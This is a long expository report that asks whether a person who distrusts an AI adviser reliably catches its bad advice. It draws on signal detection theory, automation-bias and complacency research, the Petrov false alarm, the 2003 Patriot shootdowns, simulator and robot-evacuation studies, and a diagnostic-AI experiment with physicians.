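# Whether a person who distrusts an AI's instructions is a reliable check on that AI's behaviour

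## The claim, and what a distrustful person must be able to do

Many AI systems only give advice, and a person decides what to do with it. A doctor looks at a suggested diagnosis, a shopper at a recommended product, a caseworker at a risk score. An arrangement in which a person can review, override or stop an AI system is usually known as human oversight, and the European Union's AI Act calls for it in high-stakes uses. People filled this role before AI, and engineers and psychologists have studied for decades how well they perform it in cockpits, power plants and hospitals. Other psychologists have studied a related question, how people decide whether to believe one another.

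According to a common argument, the person's distrust is the safeguard. Advice causes harm only if someone acts on it, so if an AI can only advise, any harm it might cause, whether from a fault or a hostile aim, depends on a human decision, and the person can refuse. Refusing is easier than most safety measures because the person doesn't need to know how the system works or what the right answer is, only that this answer is not good enough to act on. One refusal early in a chain of bad instructions can also stop everything that would have followed. Warnings should strengthen the safeguard, since someone who expects bad advice has a reason to examine it more closely. The best-known example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a missile alarm to be false.

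All this makes a refusal possible, but not necessarily likely. According to the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025), the mere presence of a human in the process will probably not prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes, often because the organisation has set up the oversight badly or the person lacks control over the system.

### From doubt to a changed outcome

For distrust to prevent a harm, four things have to happen.

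1. The person becomes suspicious. Something about the adviser, the situation or the advice prompts the thought that it might be wrong.
2. The person tells bad advice from good. A suspicion about the adviser in general has to turn into a correct judgement about this recommendation.
3. The person acts on the doubt, by refusing, checking or stopping, even when that is slow, awkward or risky for their job.
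4. The refusal takes effect. The harmful thing does not happen anyway through another person, another system or a second attempt.

This report introduces this ordering to compare cases from very different fields. Writers on oversight divide the subject differently. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, concentrate on detecting errors, including both inaccurate and unfair outputs. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask more broadly what makes oversight effective and compare their answer with the proposed AI Act.

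Because each step depends on the one before, the chances of success multiply. Someone who succeeds at each of the four steps 90% of the time stops only about 66% of the bad advice (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Someone who always fails at one step stops none of it, however good they are at the other three.

### Trust, reliance and the errors people make with machines

Trust here means what a person believes about an adviser's competence and intentions, and reliance means what the person does with the advice. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review, makes nearly the same distinction, classing trust as an attitude that rests on beliefs and reliance as a behaviour. Workload, time pressure and self-confidence also affect reliance, so an operator may trust a machine and still not have time to switch it on. People can also rely on a machine they don't trust, which matters more for safety. In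 experiments that Skitka reported to NASA in *Automation*, volunteers underestimated an automated aid's reliability and followed its false directives anyway.

Calibration is the match between how much a person relies on an adviser and how often the adviser is right. (Lee and See apply the word to trust rather than to reliance.) A well-calibrated person can still follow bad advice. Suppose an adviser is right 80 times in 100, and a person follows exactly 80 of its 100 recommendations. The person is perfectly calibrated, yet may have followed all 20 bad recommendations and rejected 20 good ones.

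Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's recommendation, or to assume all is well when it reports no problem, instead of checking for oneself. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a recent review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias leads to commission errors, in which a person does something wrong because the machine recommended it, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it.

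Both can do a good deal of harm even when the machine is useful overall. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment with software that alerts prescribers to drug errors. Correct support cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than a comparison group without the software.

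Omission errors are a problem for the argument about refusal. That argument rests on the premise that advice does harm only if someone acts on it, but when a machine fails to report a danger, the harm comes from not acting, and a distrustful person has no instruction to refuse. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Distrust could have helped the crew only by making them take their own bearings when nothing seemed wrong, which is much more demanding than refusing a suspicious order.

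People tend to stop making such checks when a machine usually works, which is called complacency. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch an imperfect decision aid's errors when it has been generally reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift.

The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting an algorithm's advice more than its record warrants. Psychologists have produced it in experiments, and it has also occurred in industry. Lee and See cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. Lee and See call this disuse and distinguish it from misuse, which is relying on a machine when it does not merit it. Any account of distrust as a safeguard has to count both failures, since a person who refuses everything makes no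 commission errors but is useless as a reviewer.

### Why distrust alone moves the threshold

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how an observer decides, from uncertain evidence, whether something is present. Here, the observer is trying to detect a fault in a piece of advice.

Suppose a reviewer scores each recommendation by how wrong it seems. The scores of sound recommendations follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of harmful recommendations follow the same curve around a higher mean. The distance between the two means is the reviewer's sensitivity, written d'. If d' is small, the curves overlap a great deal, and many sound recommendations seem worse than many harmful ones. The reviewer picks a threshold and rejects every recommendation that scores above it.

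An outsider cannot see these impressions but can count results. The hit rate H is the share of harmful recommendations that the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of sound ones that the reviewer rejects. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the standard formulas:

d' = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so Z(0.5) is 0 and Z(0.84) is about 1. The quantity c describes where the threshold lies. It is 0 when the threshold is midway between the two averages, and negative when the reviewer is more inclined to reject. Studies define a hit differently. Here it means a correctly rejected error, as in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), where the overseers are language models.

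General distrust of an adviser applies equally to every recommendation, so it doesn't help a reviewer identify which ones are faulty. The sensible response is to demand less evidence before rejecting a recommendation, but this doesn't make the reviewer any better at distinguishing good advice from bad. For that, the reviewer needs evidence that differs between the two, which could come from knowledge of the subject, an independent instrument or a colleague's opinion.

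In a hypothetical example, an adviser issues 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are harmful and 980 are sound. Three reviewers go through them.

| Reviewer | d' | c | Harmful advice caught (of 20) | Sound advice wrongly rejected (of 980) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 | 0 | about 14 | about 302 |
| Distrustful | 1 | −1 | about 19 | about 678 |
| Neutral, with better discrimination | 3 | 0 | about 19 | about 65 |

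For the neutral reviewer with d' = 1, the threshold is 0.5, halfway between 0 and 1. About 69% of harmful recommendations and 31% of sound ones lie above it. The distrustful reviewer lowers the threshold by 1, to −0.5, so 93% of harmful recommendations and 69% of sound ones lie above it. In the last row, the averages are 3 apart and the threshold is 1.5. That reviewer also catches 93% of harmful recommendations, but rejects less than 7% of sound ones.

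So distrust stops about five more harmful recommendations, but it also rejects some 375 more sound ones, or about 78 for each extra harm prevented. If letting one harmful recommendation through is more than about 78 times as bad as discarding a sound one, the distrustful reviewer does better overall than a neutral reviewer who is equally good at telling the two apart. The harm is easily that bad when the recommendation is to launch missiles on a false alarm, but not when it is to use a slightly inferior treatment, and avoiding a few of those would mean withholding hundreds of useful ones.

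The distrustful reviewer also loses credibility, because only about one in 37 of their rejections is correct, compared with more than one in five for the reviewer with d' = 3. Colleagues who see that record may well start to overrule the rejections, and then the reviewer's distrust no longer changes the outcome. A reviewer with d' = 0 who rejects 69% of sound advice also rejects 69% of harmful advice, so their rejections do nothing to separate the two.

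The best reply for a defender of the argument is that suspicion can lead a person to check, and checking can raise sensitivity. But the improvement then comes from the checking rather than from distrust alone, and checking requires time and something to check against. A person who distrusts a diagnosis is in a much better position if they can order a second test.

Benk and Miller's experiment gives some support to treating sensitivity and threshold separately. Their 290 participants looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present, some without help and others with simulated AI assistance that was right 70% of the time. Participants who received recommendations needed less evidence to declare a theme present than the unaided group, with c lower by 0.19 to 0.34, depending on the design. Those who received tools for exploring the evidence, but no recommendation, kept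 thresholds close to those of the unaided group. Sensitivity did not differ significantly between conditions. Task knowledge was associated with better sensitivity but not with a different threshold. The experimenters varied the kind of help, not the participants' distrust, and a "hit" in their study means finding a real theme, so the result does not bear directly on wary reviewers. It does show that an influence can change how readily people say a theme is present without improving their ability to tell whether it is.

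### Vigilant listeners and inattentive monitors

Two general positions lead to different expectations about what people will do with bad advice. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in his book *Not Born Yesterday* that people are hard to fool. He reasons that communication can last only if listeners benefit from it on the whole. If people believed whatever they heard, speakers with interests of their own would exploit them until listening did more harm than good. Since human communication did last, Mercier concludes that people must have ways of filtering what they hear. He calls this filtering open vigilance because it lets in most beneficial messages and keeps out most harmful ones.

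He argues that people check a message against what they already believe and against the arguments offered for it. They also consider whether the speaker is likely to know, has their interests at heart, and can be held to account later. As evidence, he cites the poor record of mass persuasion, including election flyers and automated calls whose net effect on presidential votes is close to zero. He thinks that when people's vigilance fails, they mostly reject things that are true and useful, such as the case for vaccination.

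Mercier admits that people judge with the knowledge and intuitions they have, so a false claim can feel right when those are mistaken. People today must also judge matters that nothing in their past prepared them for. Mercier himself was once fooled into giving twenty euros to a stranger who claimed to be a doctor without his wallet. The stranger handed him a business card with the number of a secretary who did not exist, which made it seem that the man could be held to account.

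In *Book Review*, a reviewer at Traditions of Conflict accepts the book's claim that writers have greatly exaggerated the average person's gullibility, but finds its claim that vigilance makes deception rare and unsuccessful far less persuasive. The distinction is useful for AI advice because an adviser whose attempts at deception mostly fail may still do serious harm if it speaks to enough people, or if a single success is enough to cause that harm.

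The second position comes from human factors, the study of people at work with machines. Its classic statement is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses process plants where a computer runs the process and an operator watches for trouble. Bainbridge observed that designers automate because they think the operator is unreliable, then leave that same operator to supervise the automated system.

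The simplest part of her argument concerns attention. Even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Operators also do not monitor a machine effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring them to keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

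A company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account. The operator therefore cannot check in real time whether the computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make those decisions, it is hard to see why it should be good enough to overrule them. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". Operators who only watch also lose the practice they would need to take over, which they have to do when the plant is behaving strangely.

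She also considered the operator who does doubt the machine. An operator who disagrees with the computer can trace back through its decisions to find where the disagreement starts only if it decides by methods, and at a speed, that a person can follow. Otherwise the operator has, in the terms used above, doubt without sensitivity. She did not think that planned failures would keep operators usefully alert either, because they would stop trusting the system. She cited a study in which computer help made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

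However, Bainbridge did not think people always defer to machines. She knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people. The operators' willingness to refuse the machine does not show that refusing it improved anything.

Later work has mostly agreed with her diagnosis. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields that depend on technology and found the ironies still present, although the technology had become faster and more reliable. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects, from within the discipline, that specialists treat variation in human performance as a liability to control, when few of their own solutions would work without it. Such variation includes an operator departing from the procedure because something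 looks wrong, which sometimes saves the plant.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses ten datasets of people taking AI advice, and its results partly support both sides. The datasets cover more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on subjects from skin cancer to faked videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it was wrong and the person had the correct answer, the person kept that answer in 80% of cases. This made people a fairly good check on the AI's errors, and a better one than independent second judges, who sided against the mistaken AI only 47% of the time when asked to break the tie without seeing any AI advice.

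But when the AI disagreed and was right, people still rejected its answer 66% of the time, compared with 80% when it was wrong. Those pooled rates give a sensitivity (d') of about 0.4, well below that of even the weaker reviewers in the worked example. The people in these datasets were hard to influence, as Mercier would expect, but what protected them was mostly reluctance to change their minds and only to a small extent an ability to recognise bad advice. They also had an advantage that many AI users lack, because on a question with two possible answers, a person who disagrees with a wrong AI already has the right answer and only needs to keep it.

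### What each view predicts

If Mercier is right, suspicion should come readily when an adviser has a visible interest of its own or contradicts something people know. Warnings should work, because they provide the kind of information about a source that vigilance depends on. Rejecting good advice should be a more common mistake than accepting bad advice. Vigilance should fail mostly when people lack knowledge of their own or can't see the adviser's interest.

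If the human-factors view is right, people will often fail to become suspicious of a machine, especially when it has a good record and they are busy. A warning given once should wear off over a long run of correct answers. Expertise should help less than hoped where experts have handed the machine the work that made them expert. Even a person who does become suspicious should have trouble finding the error if the machine is faster or better informed than they are.

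The two views disagree partly because they draw on different kinds of adviser. Mercier's evidence concerns people who want something from their listeners, while Bainbridge's concerns control systems, which have faults but no motives. A conversational AI can resemble either, because it argues and reassures as a salesman does and can also build up the long record of correct answers that makes an operator stop looking. The views differ most over an adviser that has been right for months and then gives one piece of bad advice on a subject the person knows well. Mercier would expect the person to notice that the advice conflicts with what they know, and Bainbridge would expect the person to have stopped checking by then. Both would expect distrust to be a poor check on an adviser that hides its interest and knows more than the person does.

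## A missile alarm, a cockpit simulator and an evacuation robot

Warning systems, flight computers and guide robots have no interests to hide, so their users only have to watch for faults. These machines are also much older than chatbots, so there has been time for investigators to reconstruct real failures and for psychologists to count people's errors in the laboratory.

### What Petrov knew, and what he decided

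On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre of Oko, a Soviet satellite system for detecting missile launches. Oko reported one launch from the United States, then four more. Petrov told his commander that the system was giving false information. He was right, because sunlight on high clouds had produced the signals.

He later gave several reasons. According to WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017), he had been trained to expect an all-out nuclear assault, but the alarm showed only a handful of missiles. The system was also fairly new, and he did not completely trust it. The Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015) adds that Soviet ground radar could not confirm a launch, and that Petrov knew the radar was more reliable than the satellites.

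Some of these reasons were better than others. Distrust of a new system would, on its own, have led Petrov to dismiss a real attack too. The number of missiles was better evidence, because an attack would probably involve a different number than a malfunction would show. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives this as his main reason: he expected the United States to open a nuclear war with a barrage that would cripple the Soviet Union. The radar was an independent instrument, which is what someone in doubt most needs, but it could detect missiles only well after launch. When Petrov made his judgement, it would have shown nothing whether or not the attack was real. The lack of radar detections became strong evidence some minutes later, when real missiles would have come into view.

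Petrov was also lucky. He recalled the decision as 50/50, and his main reason for doubting the alarm worked only because the fault happened to produce five false launches. If the same clouds had produced two hundred, his training would have given him a reason to believe the alarm.

Petrov could decide only what to tell his superiors. He had no authority to launch missiles or call off a launch. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert quoted by WGBH, says that under the protocols Petrov should have reported the attack up the chain of command. Petrov reported a malfunction instead, and nobody acted on the alarm. He therefore passed all four steps that a refusal requires. How large a disaster he prevented is uncertain, because the Soviet leadership might have waited for the radar too, even if he had reported an attack.

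### The Patriot shootdowns

In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew. A Patriot battery tracks incoming objects by radar and fires missiles at those it classifies as threats. Its operators see the computers' results as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reconstructs the loss of a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. A symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming directly towards them. The crew sent a coded identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and both men in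 the Tornado died.

The crew did check, but the check was much weaker than it looked. The Patriot computer uses the lack of an IFF reply as one of its criteria for classing an object as a hostile missile. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that no cockpit warning revealed, and that a reply would have prevented the classification. The crew took the lack of a reply as support for what the screen showed, but the classification on the screen already depended on that missing reply. Petrov's radar, by contrast, did not depend on the satellites.

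The crew had little other information. Their battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they lacked a full picture of the surrounding airspace. Nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because its programmers had based them on the many types in service worldwide rather than those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado met those criteria when it began its descent.

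According to the Ministry of Defence, Patriot crews were also trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training did not concentrate on identifying false alarms. A crew member who held fire would have been going against doctrine as well as the system. A US Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) adds that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track other air traffic had atrophied. Bainbridge had predicted this loss of skill in operators who mostly watch. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

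Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names the American pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White. The system misidentified his aircraft as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, examined both losses and a third incident, in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the battery had mistakenly tracked the aircraft first. The board found that the encrypted form of IFF had performed very poorly and that many training exercises had already exposed the problem.

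The board's figures also show that there was good reason to doubt a missile alarm. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. If the computers had wrongly classed, say, one friendly sortie in 1,000 as a missile, they would have raised about 41 false alarms alongside nine real ones. More than four alarms in five would have been false, even though the computers were right about 99.9% of friendly flights. The board thought the largely automatic operating procedure was necessary for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to skies full of friendly aircraft.

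Here a general reluctance to fire might have been enough, even if the crew could not tell what the object was. The British inquiry judged that if they had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. This is about as good a case for distrust as the record contains, but the crew did not delay, because their training, their orders and the time limit all favoured firing.

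But waiting is dangerous when the alarm is real, because an anti-radiation missile would have struck the battery itself. The Patriots also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths. Crews who hesitated over every alarm might have let some through. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight and control. It also recommended better identification and links to other air defences, which would give operators other information to check the screen against.

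In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that their combat system had correctly identified as civilian, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). Like Petrov, the crew trusted their own judgement over the system's output, but under extreme stress they misidentified the aircraft. People tell Petrov's story because the alarm was false, so its fame doesn't show how often officers who overrule a warning system are right.

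Armies have since sped up the decisions that such operators review. Kahn and colleagues describe the Maven Smart System, which the United States uses to identify targets. Using it, 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. In the war against Iran, getting senior commanders the information for a decision reportedly took minutes, when it had once taken hours or days. Faster decisions leave less time for the kind of delay that would probably have saved the Tornado.

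### Counting the errors in a simulator

Inquiries reconstruct single disasters, so they cannot measure how often people follow a machine that is wrong. To measure this, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students fly a simple simulator, in a study published in 1999 as *Does automation bias decision-making?* Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while also watching four gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone, or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map, the student had to press the right button. There were 100 of these events over eight flights of just over eight minutes each.

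Half the students had only the gauges and the map. The other half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong directive on six others. The experimenters told these students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake, but that the other instruments were always accurate. Those instruments were on the same screen, so the students could use them to check the aid.

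Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it failed to announce. Students without it missed an average of 0.18 (3%) of the same events, which shows that the events weren't simply hard to notice. The difference between the groups is the omission effect. When the aid gave a wrong directive, which happened six times, students followed it 3.92 times on average (65%). Only one student never followed a wrong directive, and 23% followed all six. These commission errors had no comparison group, because students without the aid had no directives to follow.

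The aid was 94% accurate in reporting events, but the students estimated its accuracy at about 81%. Despite this general doubt, they usually did not check the particular directive they were given.

The correlations in Skitka's table suggest that students who doubted the aid more made fewer mistakes. The more wrong directives a student thought the aid had given, the fewer omission errors (−0.35) and commission errors (−0.44) that student made. But Skitka writes in her summary that the students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. Even if the table is right, the doubt could have resulted from careful checking, since a student who checked the gauges often would have caught more of the aid's mistakes and rated it lower.

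The aid still did more good than harm. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those who did not. But the aid alone was right on 88, so adding a person improved the result by less than one event in 100. On average, students corrected nearly half of the aid's 12 failures (about 5.6), but they lost almost all of that benefit by getting about five of the other 88 events wrong, even though the aid had told them what to do.

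Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) cited the results as a reason to worry about modern cockpits. But the participants were students earning course credit, not pilots, and someone whose life depends on the instruments might check them more carefully.

In a related study, Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens have replaced most of the dials, on flight scenarios with opportunities for both kinds of error. The researchers tried to make some pilots more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. However, pilots who reported feeling accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this pattern only when they reanalysed the data, and careful pilots may simply be the ones who feel responsible. Still,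 the study suggests that an employer cannot produce vigilance just by telling people they will be held to account.

The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing evidence that had not been there. When they explained their decisions, they mentioned cues they would have expected to accompany the event. This makes it harder to learn from failures, because a person who did not check may sincerely report that they did. It is also a reason for some caution about Petrov's account of his reasons, which he was still giving to reporters more than 30 years later.

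### Why attention lapses, and what restores it

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed this research and proposed that complacency and automation bias have a common basis in attention. A person with several tasks has to divide attention between them. If an aid is usually right, they have a reason to check the raw information behind its advice less often and spend the time on other tasks. This usually does no harm, so they check even less, and they do not notice when the aid fails.

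On this account, people who have something else to do can follow a machine into an error without believing it is infallible. That fits the simulator students, who had a joystick to work. It also fits Lyell and Coiera's finding, which Kahn and colleagues quote, that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was constantly highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Making an adviser more reliable can therefore make its remaining mistakes more dangerous.

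Looking at the right instrument does not always prevent these errors either. Some people who make them have skipped part of the check. Others have read the instrument that contradicted the machine and believed the machine instead, and others have looked straight at the instrument without taking in what it showed. An organisation that records whether staff opened the right screen would count the last two groups as having checked.

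Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects both experts and beginners, and both teams and individuals, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. They also found that simple practice does not overcome complacency. The evidence on training is a little more encouraging than their conclusion. In a second simulator experiment, Skitka assigned 144 students to work alone or in pairs. Some were told that they could verify the aid's directives, some that they must, and some were also taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the students saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every directive.

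Students who had learned about the two kinds of error followed 2.59 of six false directives, about a third fewer than the 3.84 followed by those who had learned only that they could verify. Telling students that they must verify did not reliably improve their performance, and neither did the on-screen prompt or having a partner. None of these measures reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. In the published crew study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick likewise reported that training about the bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and that teams did no better than people working alone.

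The difference is probably because a silent aid, like the one on the Royal Majesty, gives even a trained person no reason to be suspicious. The second crew member's failure is more surprising, since two people should have twice the chance of noticing a fault. But the experimenters gave the co-pilot 75 multiplication problems to stand in for a real co-pilot's other duties, so the co-pilot was often busy. Each partner may also have left the checking to the other. A co-pilot who only had to watch the gauges might have done better, although Bainbridge would expect that person's attention to fade within half an hour.

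The training result supports a limited version of the claim that a wary person is a safeguard. Telling people exactly how they were likely to go wrong helped more than telling them to be careful. But even the best-trained group followed 43% of the false directives, although they had accurate instruments in front of them.

### The robot that had already got lost

If attention were the whole explanation, seeing a machine fail should make people vigilant again. Seeing a failure does tend to affect people's checking more than a run of correct answers does. Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech tested a related idea with a robot in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016).

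A robot led each volunteer to a meeting room. It did this efficiently for half of them, but with the other half it first went to the wrong room and circled there. While the volunteer was inside the meeting room, the experimenters filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. The robot was waiting outside and pointed towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building, although the volunteer had come in through a doorway with exit signs.

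All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had watched it lose its way a few minutes earlier. Those participants had direct evidence that the robot was bad at finding a route, which was the skill they now needed from it, and they had a safe alternative that they had just used.

The researchers then tried other failures on small groups. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the only method that worked was having the robot make errors during the emergency itself. Even then, some people followed it the wrong way, in some cases towards a dark room blocked by furniture. A failure that people see while deciding seems to influence them much more than one they remember. This suggests that safeguards that depend on an adviser's reputation are weak, and that showing people the fault as they choose may work somewhat better.

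Participants may have followed the robot because they guessed the fire was not real, as the researchers themselves acknowledged. If so, they risked nothing by following it, and the result shows how people behave in a university study more than how they behave in a fire. Other possible reasons were that young students trust technology more than most people, that participants were being polite, or that they thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment.

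The objection is serious, and the variations only partly answer it. Someone who is playing along has no reason to stop when the robot makes a mistake during the alarm, yet some participants did stop. But a person who suspects a staged test might take an obvious fault as a sign that the experimenters want them to leave on their own. The study does establish that people may go along with a machine for reasons unconnected with trust, such as politeness or a sense of what the situation requires. Those pressures exist outside laboratories too. An employee who privately thinks a piece of software is useless may still follow it because that seems to be the job.

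### Experience with AI and the willingness to follow it

The simulator students and the people who followed the robot were using a machine that was new to them. People also come to an AI adviser with opinions about AI in general, and *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) examined how those opinions affect reliance on its advice. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including China, Russia, Sweden and the United States. Respondents identified aircraft, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Comparing the two answers showed how far the advice had moved them.

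Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance to rise and then level off as people learned more about AI. People who know nothing about it may reject it because it is unfamiliar. A little knowledge can make people overconfident, because they know what the technology can do but not where it fails. People who know a lot should be able to judge whether to use or question an algorithm's answer.

The results broadly matched. Respondents with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to show algorithm aversion. Those with somewhat more were prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most experienced. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's overall trust in AI and whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent. On this evidence, a short introduction to AI could do harm if it reduces people's initial wariness without teaching them to recognise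 errors. But the researchers measured people's backgrounds rather than assigning them, so the experienced respondents may have differed in other ways, such as education or interest in technical subjects.

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the general public was a reasonable sample because identifying aircraft is a job for fairly junior personnel, and they saw no reason to expect such personnel to do it differently from the public. In a later study, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the original public sample who were similar in age and education. They had thought officers might rely on AI more than civilians do because they need to decide quickly, or less because their training makes them careful with it.

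The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public and relied on the algorithm more appropriately. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and the responsible use of military technology. The researchers think this helps, though they say they cannot prove it. Cadets differ from civilians in many ways besides their courses. They also answered about two years after the public did, by which time chatbots had become far more familiar. The 45% of invited cadets who completed the survey may have been the more conscientious ones, although they all received a small amount of course credit.

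Still, the finding matters for the Patriot case because it suggests that an army can train people to use a machine's advice without training them simply to trust it. But the cadets were doing an analyst's task and were not under attack, so the study cannot show how well they would use that advice if they had only a minute to decide, as the Patriot crew did.

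## Doctors working with a diagnostic AI that fails

Doctors can examine the same patient or image as a diagnostic AI and reach their own conclusion. If expertise turns distrust into a reliable check, it should do so in medicine.

### Forty heart sounds

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, gave 48 physicians an AI that became less and less accurate. Each physician listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal, using the AI's recommendation and two visualisations of the sound. The researchers told the physicians that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but set its recommendations by hand so that it was right on nine of the first ten sounds, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the image on the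 screen also came from a different recording than the sound, as an extra sign that something had gone badly wrong.

Half the physicians saw the AI's recommendation, heard the sound, and then gave their answer. The other half heard the sound, gave an answer, and rated their confidence in it before they saw the recommendation. They could then replay the sound and change their answer. After every fifth sound, all the physicians rated their agreement with the statement "I trust the system" from 1 to 5.

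Average accuracy fell from about 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The answers that physicians gave before seeing the recommendation were about as accurate at the end as at the start, so the sounds had not become harder. After the experiment, six of the 48 physicians (12.5%) mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed.

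The physicians resisted some of the bad advice. In the last block every recommendation was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so 58% accuracy means they rejected the AI's answer 58% of the time and ended up agreeing with it 42% of the time. They were more accurate than the AI in each of the last three blocks, but less accurate than physicians who judged the same sounds unaided. Over those 30 sounds, they would have done better without the AI. Many of them knew enough to give the right answer but abandoned it.

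The experiment provides limited evidence about experienced doctors on a ward. Of the 48 participants, 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and only 11 were experienced physicians. Allowing for experience did not change the results, but 11 people are too few to establish that experience makes no difference. Participants judged recordings without a patient to examine or vital signs to consult. The AI always went from good to useless within 40 cases, so tiredness may have affected the results. Real faults may be subtler or may come and go, which would make them harder to notice, but a doctor on a ward would also have more information to check against.

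### Trust, reliance and self-doubt

Average trust fell from 3.40 to 3.03, where 3 means neither agreeing nor disagreeing. So by the end the typical physician was neutral about an AI that was wrong every time, and still gave the same answer as the AI on about four sounds in ten. Like the students in Skitka's simulator, these physicians did not need much trust to rely on the machine.

It is less obvious why the physicians did not become more suspicious. In the procedure that Schlicker and colleagues describe, they never learned which answers were right, so they could detect the fault only by noticing that they disagreed with the AI more often. A doctor who is right about 80% of the sounds when working alone, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, would disagree with the AI on two or three of the first ten sounds, four or five of the second ten, five of the third ten and eight of the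 last ten. The doctor could not be expected to notice the change between the second ten and the third, but eight disagreements in the last ten would be hard to miss.

A doctor can't tell from a disagreement alone who is wrong, though. If the AI really were 96% accurate, it would be right in about 86% of its disagreements with this doctor, who would be sensible to give way. At 50% accuracy, it would be right in only 20% of them, and the doctor should keep the original answer every time. The accuracy figure the physicians heard at the start therefore made deference look reasonable long after it had become harmful.

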